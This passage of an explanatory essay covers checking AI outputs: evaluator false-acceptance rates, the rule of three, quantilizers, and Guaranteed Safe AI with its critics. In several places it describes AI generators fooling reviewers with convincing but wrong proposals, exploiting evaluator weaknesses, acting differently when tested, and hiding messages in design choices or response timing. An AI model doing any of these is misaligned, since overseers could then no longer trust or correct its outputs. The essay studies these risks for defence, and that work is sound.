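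This comparison favors the producer, who can choose an easy program while the checker has to handle any program. The producer may also know something that the checker doesn't. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, the check becomes easy.

### Asking for a clearer answer

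Defenders of the original claim reply that a user doesn't need to judge every possible candidate. Suppose a user asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic. The user can reject it and ask for another. Similarly, someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall can reject one that measures 6.0000001 inches and ask for a taller one.

In the terms used for pass-or-fail evaluators, this policy lowers τ to keep f low. If only one correct candidate in 50 is clear enough to accept, the system needs 50 times as many samples. The policy works only if the generator can produce candidates that are both correct and clear. If every correct answer is too complicated for the user to follow, τ is zero and asking again won't help.

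Rejecting a candidate also has to waste little time and money. Generating another short program takes almost no effort, but a company that rejects a finished building has already paid for most of it. Rejections can also cause a less obvious problem if developers train the generator on them, since it may learn what the reviewer fails to notice.

Wentworth mainly worries about bad answers that the reviewer wrongly finds clear. The reviewer then has no reason to ask again, and an adversary would search for such answers. Defenders point to contests in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code. Once someone points out the trick, even a layperson can usually understand it. Wentworth responds that this is weak evidence, because people would rarely notice tricks that were too hard to understand. The defenders suggest looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out.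 For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows the explanation.

### Sudoku, software and chairs

Confirming that something exists is often easier than confirming that nothing of a certain kind exists. To verify a finished sudoku, a checker only has to check that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the original clues are unchanged. Confirming that the puzzle has no other solution is harder, because it requires a search.

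Similarly, a sorted list is easier to check than a sorting program. One pass through the list shows whether it is in order, and comparing it with the original shows whether anything is missing. The program has to work on every list. Ten different numbers can come in about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can test, but 20 can come in about 2.4 × 10^18, which is too many to test in practice. Even without a proof that the program works, a user can check each list it returns.

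Checking outputs one at a time is less useful for security, because the first bad output may be the break-in. If a reviewer suspects that a program contains hidden malicious code, running it to test it is unsafe. Leike says rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike suggests having a second language model point out possible bugs, since confirming a reported bug is much easier than finding one. But this works better for showing that a program is flawed than for showing that it is safe, because repeated reviews can all miss the same kind of flaw.

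Another solution is to limit what the producer can submit. Malicious code is hard to detect in raw HTML, so many websites only accept a simpler format from users, which makes such code much easier to rule out.

A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in a program, but someone first has to state what the program should do. Wentworth argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that writing that statement in a formal language can take at least as much work as writing the program.

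Buyers of household goods may not know what to check. Wentworth expects that careful research into almost anything in the house would reveal faults that the buyer hadn't noticed but would have paid to avoid. For example, a chair, desk and screen may make the user hold their neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, and the pain comes much later with no obvious cause.

Critics reply that a chair's most important property is comfort, which is easy to check. One commenter added that people who learn about popular products mostly find clever design that buyers know nothing about. The two sides partly use different standards. A chair can be far better than anything the buyer could make and still have faults that the buyer would have paid to avoid. Those faults come from an incomplete specification, and faster checking won't fix them if the buyer can't say what is missing.

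Scientific papers can be hard to judge because they don't contain enough information. Wentworth's example is a paper claiming that FoxO, a family of proteins, plays a part in inflammation during a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for signs of bad statistics or invented data but can't reliably tell from the paper alone whether the result is true.

### Do convincing proposals outnumber correct ones?

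AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposes building a system that is just good enough at alignment research to help people solve the rest of the problem. People could then spend more of their time evaluating research than producing it. Commenters, mainly the alignment researchers Wentworth and Paul Christiano, debate at length whether people could evaluate the research well enough.

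Wentworth objects that a system optimized to produce proposals that look good to reviewers will also learn to fool them. Christiano replies that this depends on the subject, and that in mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising a good idea is much easier than having one, even without a formal statement to check. He places alignment somewhere between those subjects and ones where everything rests on complicated judgements. Wentworth says the subjects where checking is easy have precise definitions of their main concepts, which alignment lacks. Christiano answers that a good definition is also easier to recognise than to find.

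Another commenter put numbers on the worry, suggesting that of all texts 10,000 bits long, perhaps 2^200 are alignment proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and only 2^100 of those are correct. Wentworth argues that a large difference should be expected in general, because a proposal that looks good *and* is good has to meet an additional complicated requirement, and each such requirement rules out an enormous share of the possible texts.

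The crudest possible generator would be equally likely to write any of the promising proposals, so its precision would be 2^100 divided by 2^200, or about one in 10^30. Choosing the proposals that look best would not help. To raise precision to about 50%, the generator would have to favour each correct proposal over each wrong one by a factor of 2^100. The odds rule gives the same result, because an evaluator that accepts all of these proposals cannot improve the odds among them.

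A real generator does not choose at random from all possible texts, so the counts alone don't determine precision. Christiano points out that the same argument would imply that almost every persuasive alignment proposal written by a person is wrong, which he thinks is only partly true. Wentworth replies that people can examine their own reasoning and sometimes make it clear to others, and that it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that inventing a readable explanation is easier for it than reasoning in a way people can follow.

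This disagreement is partly about the generator's goal. Leike argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, human researchers would also be in trouble, because they couldn't convince anyone that a correct solution was correct. One commenter answers that people make honest mistakes but rarely design a proposal to look safe when it isn't. Reviewers of human work therefore rely partly on the author's good intentions. Another commenter suggests training systems to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding them for high ratings, which would remove much of the pressure to fool reviewers.

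### Does longer scrutiny help?

Christiano accepts that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but expects good work to quickly become easier when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics point out flaws, though this depends on the kind of work. A commenter offered illustrative numbers for how many wrong proposals might survive. The figures in the last column hold if all 2^100 correct proposals also survive and the generator is equally likely to write any survivor.

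| Evaluation | Proposals that still look promising | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| During training | 2^300 | 1 in 10^60 |
| An expert thinks for a day | 2^250 | 1 in 10^45 |
| An expert thinks for a month | 2^200 | 1 in 10^30 |
| An expert thinks for five years | 2^150 | 1 in 10^15 |

These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how longer scrutiny can greatly improve an evaluator and still leave it far too weak for a generator that writes persuasive proposals at random. The same evaluator may be good enough for a generator that already favours correct proposals.

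Long evaluations also limit how many candidates people can check. If each proposal takes one expert a month, 20 experts can judge 240 a year. By the 3/p rule, the generator's success rate must then be about 1.25% or higher for a 95% chance that at least one of the 240 is correct. Rejecting unclear proposals would raise the required success rate.

Cryptography shows how long learning to evaluate can take. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth as much effort as discovering the kinds of attack a good cipher has to resist. Even now, nobody has proved that AES is secure. Christiano maintains that recognising a good cipher, or a successful attack on one, is clearly easier than inventing it. Both can be right, because the commenter counts the effort of developing the evaluation method and Christiano counts the effort of using it. In the formula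 B/M + v, the effort of developing the method is B, which is very large for cryptography. It may also be large for alignment, where researchers have had much less time to do that work.

In the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike thinks a strong version of the claim, in which people can reliably avoid accepting bad proposals, is probably false. Leike is more optimistic about a weaker version in which people have AI assistance, and cites an experiment where a model's criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone. The task wasn't hard for people, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much such help would matter for research that they struggle to understand.

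### Replacing judgement with measurement

Some alignment research can be judged by measurement rather than by a reader's opinion of the proposal. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems proposed training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks measured whether each method worked and whether it preserved the model's general ability. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, including on a benchmark that the AI systems had not optimized for.

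The additional benchmark matters because a method can succeed by exploiting details of one test. In its work on automated alignment research, Anthropic found that the automated researchers tended to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they were given, so their methods might not work elsewhere. Anthropic suggests letting them test their ideas on several datasets and in several domains. Such tests are possible only for failures that someone already knows how to measure. Experts still need to read a proposal to prevent a failure that no current model exhibits.

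## Safety arguments that rest on the evaluator

If an evaluator can reliably judge what an AI system produces, people don't have to trust the system itself. Several proposals for using powerful AI safely rest on this idea. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who advocates mathematical proofs of safety, describes one in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A possibly unsafe AI system produces a program, a hardware design or a control action, along with a proof that it meets a stated goal. A trusted system checks the proof, which takes little computation, and uses the output only if the proof is valid.

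The argument needs five premises:

1. The evaluator tests every property that matters.
2. It rarely accepts a bad output from this particular generator.
3. The chance of accepting one stays low over all the tries the system makes.
4. When the evaluator accepts nothing, returning nothing is safe and affordable.
5. Nobody has trained the generator in a way that teaches it the evaluator's mistakes.

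Here a bad output is one that would do harm, and f is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator accepts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes a family of proposals, called Guaranteed Safe AI, that try to replace testing with proof because of the difficulties with each premise.

### Harms that the evaluator doesn't test for

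A specification gap lets a harmful output pass even an exact checker. Stroebl and colleagues found a mild version of this when they compared correct programs with wrong ones that had passed the same tests. For every model, the wrong programs also did worse on every measure: naming rules, comments, line length and function length. This suggests that outputs that wrongly pass one check often have other faults that no check covers.

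Harm to other systems is especially hard to specify, as one commenter on Omohundro's argument illustrates. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, or that it resists a large class of attacks. But the program might still send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the specification would have to describe every system the program could reach, including bugs nobody has found.

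One reply is to restrict what the generator may submit. For DNA synthesis machines, Omohundro suggests a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. A gatekeeper, a trusted program between the AI system and the machine, blocks everything else, so it never has to predict what a new sequence would do. This works well against an AI system that tries to make a known pathogen, but it is less useful with one that designs medicines, because most of its proposals will not be on the list and the board will still have to judge them.

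An accepted output could also contain a hidden message. If a million different designs meet the specification, the generator's choice among them can carry about 20 bits of information. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The generator can then only give the one right answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, the evaluator could instead limit how much information the choice carries. Commenters wonder how much valuable work has provably unique solutions, and one points out that the system's response time could also carry a message.

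### The rule of three

To measure f, testers can give the evaluator n bad outputs and count how many it accepts. If it accepts none, they can be 95% confident only that f is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which also applies to p after a run of failed samples. To show that f is below one in a million, they need about three million bad outputs with no false acceptances. If there is one false acceptance, the limit rises to about 4.7/n and they need about 4.7 million bad outputs.

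Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is three in a million. The confidence that the rate is below one in a million is 1 − 1/e, or 63%, so "probably" is correct but not very reassuring. They add that the conclusion may stop being true, for example if human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

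Three million bad outputs are hard to collect. If one output in 1,000 is bad, the generator has to produce three billion outputs, and someone has to label them. Testers can write bad outputs themselves, but the measured f then applies to the testers' outputs and may be far too low for the generator's. Zhou and colleagues found large differences in f between generators with the same evaluator. A stronger evaluator may not solve the problem. They found that when the generator was strong, GPT-4o as the evaluator sometimes improved results no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither helped much.

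The rule also assumes that the generator behaves the same way in testing and in use. A generator that can recognise a test might produce bad outputs only in use, and no number of test samples would reveal that.

Using several evaluators reduces the number of samples needed, provided that their errors are independent. If each of two evaluators accepts one bad output in 1,000, both accept the same one only once in a million, and testers can check each evaluator with about 3,000 bad outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for cars with several kinds of sensor and for groups of models that screen inputs. But if the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept a bad output is

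f² + ρf(1 − f)

With ρ = 0.39, the average correlation among nine judge models in the study that Bay and Yearick cite, the chance is about one in 2,600 instead of one in a million.

### Counting every try

A small f per output can still add up to a large risk. If the system makes N bad candidates, the chance that the evaluator accepts at least one is at most N × f, and close to it when N × f is small. To keep that chance below δ, the operator must keep N below δ/f. When the only evidence is that the evaluator rejected n bad outputs in testing, f could be as high as 3/n, so the limit is

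N = δn/3

If an evaluator rejects all 30,000 bad outputs in a test, an operator who wants to keep the risk of accepting any bad candidate below 1% can expose it to only 100 of them in use.

Operators usually can't tell harmful candidates from good ones the evaluator rejected by mistake, so the cautious policy is to count every attempt, including requests reworded after a rejection and attempts by other copies of the same model. Otherwise a team could keep asking until a bad output passed, then report only the last check.

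Best-of-N needs even more testing because one rare candidate can decide the result. If a bad answer turns up once in 33,000 draws and outscores everything else, best-of-1,000 would return it about 3% of the time, but a test with 3,000 draws would probably miss it. Sarkar and Baichoo prove that measuring accuracy to within ε for every number of samples up to K takes on the order of K/ε generated answers, however consistent the results look. For K = 1,000 and ε = 1%, that is about 100,000 answers.

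### Quantilizers

Limiting how strongly a system selects for high scores gives some protection against both rare bad candidates and over-optimization. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed doing this with a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution γ of actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top share q, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

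Actions in the top share become 1/q times as likely as before, and the quantilizer never takes the others. No action's probability Q(a) can therefore exceed γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of picking an action from γ without selection. If one action in a million from γ does harm, at most one in 10,000 from a 0.01-quantilizer does, even if the evaluator gives harmful actions the highest scores. Taylor also proves that no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility.

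The imaginary evaluator from the discussion of best-of-N, which overrates the top 1% of candidates, shows how much the choice of q matters.

| Share q | Most that selection can multiply harm | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 1 | 41.3% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 86.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 83% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 20% |

Best-of-100 has the same limit on harm as a 0.01-quantilizer, because neither makes any answer more than 100 times as likely as the generator does. If scores are normally distributed, the quantilizer's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the generator's mean, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. A system can implement the quantilizer by drawing 10,000 candidates and returning a random one from the best 100. Drawing more candidates does not loosen the limit as long as the system still picks at random from the top 1%.

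Limiting selection also loses relatively little quality. With a perfect evaluator and normally distributed quality, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the expected gain only from 2.51 to 3.85 standard deviations but makes the limit on harm 100 times looser.

But the strength of this limit depends on the base distribution. If one in 100 of the generator's outputs is harmful, a 0.01-quantilizer could return only harmful ones. A quantilizer therefore suits a generator that is mediocre but rarely dangerous. It does not support an argument that treats the generator as completely untrusted, because it requires some trust in the generator as well as the evaluator.

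MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the limits on individual actions can multiply. If a disaster takes six particular actions in a row, and a 0.1-quantilizer makes each of them ten times as likely, the whole sequence becomes a million times as likely. Quantilizers also perform poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

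### When returning nothing is costly

Rejecting every candidate is harmless when the task is to prove a theorem, but it can be harmful when the task is to drive a car on a motorway or control a power grid, because the system has to do something.

The scoring rule that Stroebl and colleagues use gives a missing answer a value of 0. If it costs A instead, using an accepted answer becomes worthwhile when

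precision > (L − A) / (1 + L)

where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs L. With L = 8, raising A from 0 to 4 lowers the threshold from 89% to 44%, so the operator does better to use answers that are more likely to be wrong than right. An evaluator that rejects most good outputs will put operators in this position often.

A trusted backup can make rejections less disruptive. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system and a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier only has to confirm that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps, rather than prove that the advanced controller is safe forever. If those steps would make recovery impossible, the backup takes over. The design requires a working backup, which is more realistic for a power grid than for a task that only the AI system can do.

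Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verified software won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. If he is right, a developer who uses only verified outputs may lose customers to a competitor who doesn't.

### Training against the evaluator

Developers often train a generator with the same kind of evaluator that later checks its outputs. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained on feedback from an imperfect evaluator may learn to exploit the evaluator's weaknesses instead of solving the task.

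A simple calculation shows how far this could go. In Wu and colleagues' idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by some factor w. When the evaluator makes mistakes, bad answers that it accepts benefit as well, and the share of bad answers that pass rises from f to

wf / (1 − f + wf)

With f = 0.001 and w = 1,000, this is 50%. Precision on the problem stays the same, because training makes good accepted answers more likely by the same factor. But if the generator can't solve the problem, training reinforces only false acceptances. Real training can be worse than this, since a trick that works on one problem may carry over to others. Testers therefore have to measure f again after training, preferably with a final evaluator that wasn't used in training, although this won't help with mistakes that both evaluators make.

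If f is zero, it stays zero for any w, which favours proof checkers. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published by the British research funding agency ARIA, David Dalrymple says that a trusted proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. A generator could still learn to satisfy the specification in ways that nobody wanted.

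People also use evaluators to screen training data, but Anthropic reported in October 2026 that data that passes safety screening can still make a model misaligned.

### Is crudeness a protection?

A random generator finds the evaluator's mistakes only by chance. If an evaluator wrongly accepts one in a billion random bad outputs, a random generator needs about three billion bad tries for a 95% chance of getting one accepted, while a generator built to exploit a known mistake needs only one try.

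By the same reasoning, if no bad output is more than R times as common among a new generator's bad outputs as among those in the test, the new generator's f is at most R times the measured value. For a random mutator that works the same way in testing and in use, R is 1. For a system that can look for flaws in the evaluator, nobody knows a useful limit on R. A random mutator also can't recognise when it is being tested or choose among acceptable designs to send a message.

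Experiments with language models weakly support the same conclusion. The original HumanEval tests caught a larger share of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs than of GPT-4o's, but nothing suggests that either model was trying to fool the tests.

Selection can undo the protection that a crude generator gives against the evaluator's mistakes. GenProg's random changes, for example, kept producing patches that passed the tests by removing features. In an evolutionary search, each high-scoring candidate becomes the starting point for others, so the search moves towards the evaluator's mistakes even if the individual changes are random. A crude generator protects best when the system draws candidates independently and never learns from the results.

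It also has a price. Assume that the evaluator accepts every good output.

| Generator | p | f | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% |
| Capable and honest | 0.5 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Capable, submits only bad outputs that it knows will pass | 0 | 1 | 0% |

An honest, capable generator is much safer than a crude one, even though the evaluator catches fewer of its mistakes. The crude generator is the better choice only if deliberate deception is a serious possibility.

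Limiting what a generator knows may give some of the same protection with less effort. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. It could become very good at proofs while learning little about the outside world or how to influence people, though it might still learn about flaws in the theorem prover.

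### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want the evaluator's approval to come with a mathematical guarantee. Their approach has three components:

- The **world model** describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** proves that an output or a system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

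These arguments place no conditions on the generator, which can remain a black box. In one example, a language model translates software from C to Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave the same as the old one and contain none of the listed security flaws. The world model defines which inputs the program can receive and what an attacker can do.

Each component can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

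| Component | A weak version | The most ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification | Human judges' intuitions | A complete description of everything people want |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Strong guarantees need at least a verifier that can report, after a limited time, how much it has left unchecked. Proofs don't have to be readable to be reliable, since a program of a few hundred lines can check them. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the change they want to the improvement in bridge building. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

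A sound proof removes the need to estimate f from samples or to count retries. The safety argument then depends mainly on whether the world model and the specification are right.

### World models and their critics

The broadest objection is that safety cannot be verified even in principle. A paper by Alfonseca and colleagues argues from computability theory that nobody can guarantee that a superintelligent system will never act unsafely. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, replies that this does not rule out practical work on safety. Omohundro's answer, similar to the earlier one about programs that halt, is that engineers can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, and a gatekeeper can reject the rest.

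A more practical objection is that a model differs from the world it describes. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that the formal guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander covered only bugs in its onboard software, not the landing itself or a failed transistor. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

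Biology would be harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that even with the three components, developers would still have to show that the world model matches reality, and would prefer that they spend the time listing possible threats and examining each directly.

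Ammann replies that a world model has to be correct but doesn't have to be exact. It can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact value. For viruses, a verifier could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and block any virus that might be able to enter a cell. Ammann accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies, so it is another case of rejecting some good candidates to avoid accepting bad ones. The verifier would also miss some dangers, such as Dickson's example of DNA inserted directly into a cell by gene editing, which doesn't need a viral protein to get in.

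Errors in the world model also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of failure at each step is ε = 0.001, the chance of no failure is 95% over 50 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Dickson expects that guarantees about the physical world will at best be approximate and cover short periods. Ammann agrees that how long a guarantee can last is an open question, but thinks short guarantees are enough if the system has to pass verification again before it continues. A monitor would also compare the model's predictions with what actually happens and switch to a backup when they differ.

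In a comment on Ammann's replies, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds also calls the approach "vaporware" and asks for a working demonstration. Another commenter sees the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several, and so considers the name "guaranteed" misleading. Ammann says the approach does not promise complete safety and suits areas that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. Ammann does not think it suits chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what is safe to say.

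That leaves out much of what people use AI for, and the plans have since changed. Dalrymple started a British government-funded programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. In November 2025 it dropped a plan to fund specialised AI systems for writing models and proofs, because general models were improving faster than expected. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million for that work to tools for formal modelling and verification. It also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and was concentrating on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

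Proofs are becoming easier to obtain, as OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions behind the proofs. For this reason, the programme is also funding ways for people to examine those specifications and assumptions, including tools that look for hidden assumptions and for outputs that meet the specification but do something users would not accept.
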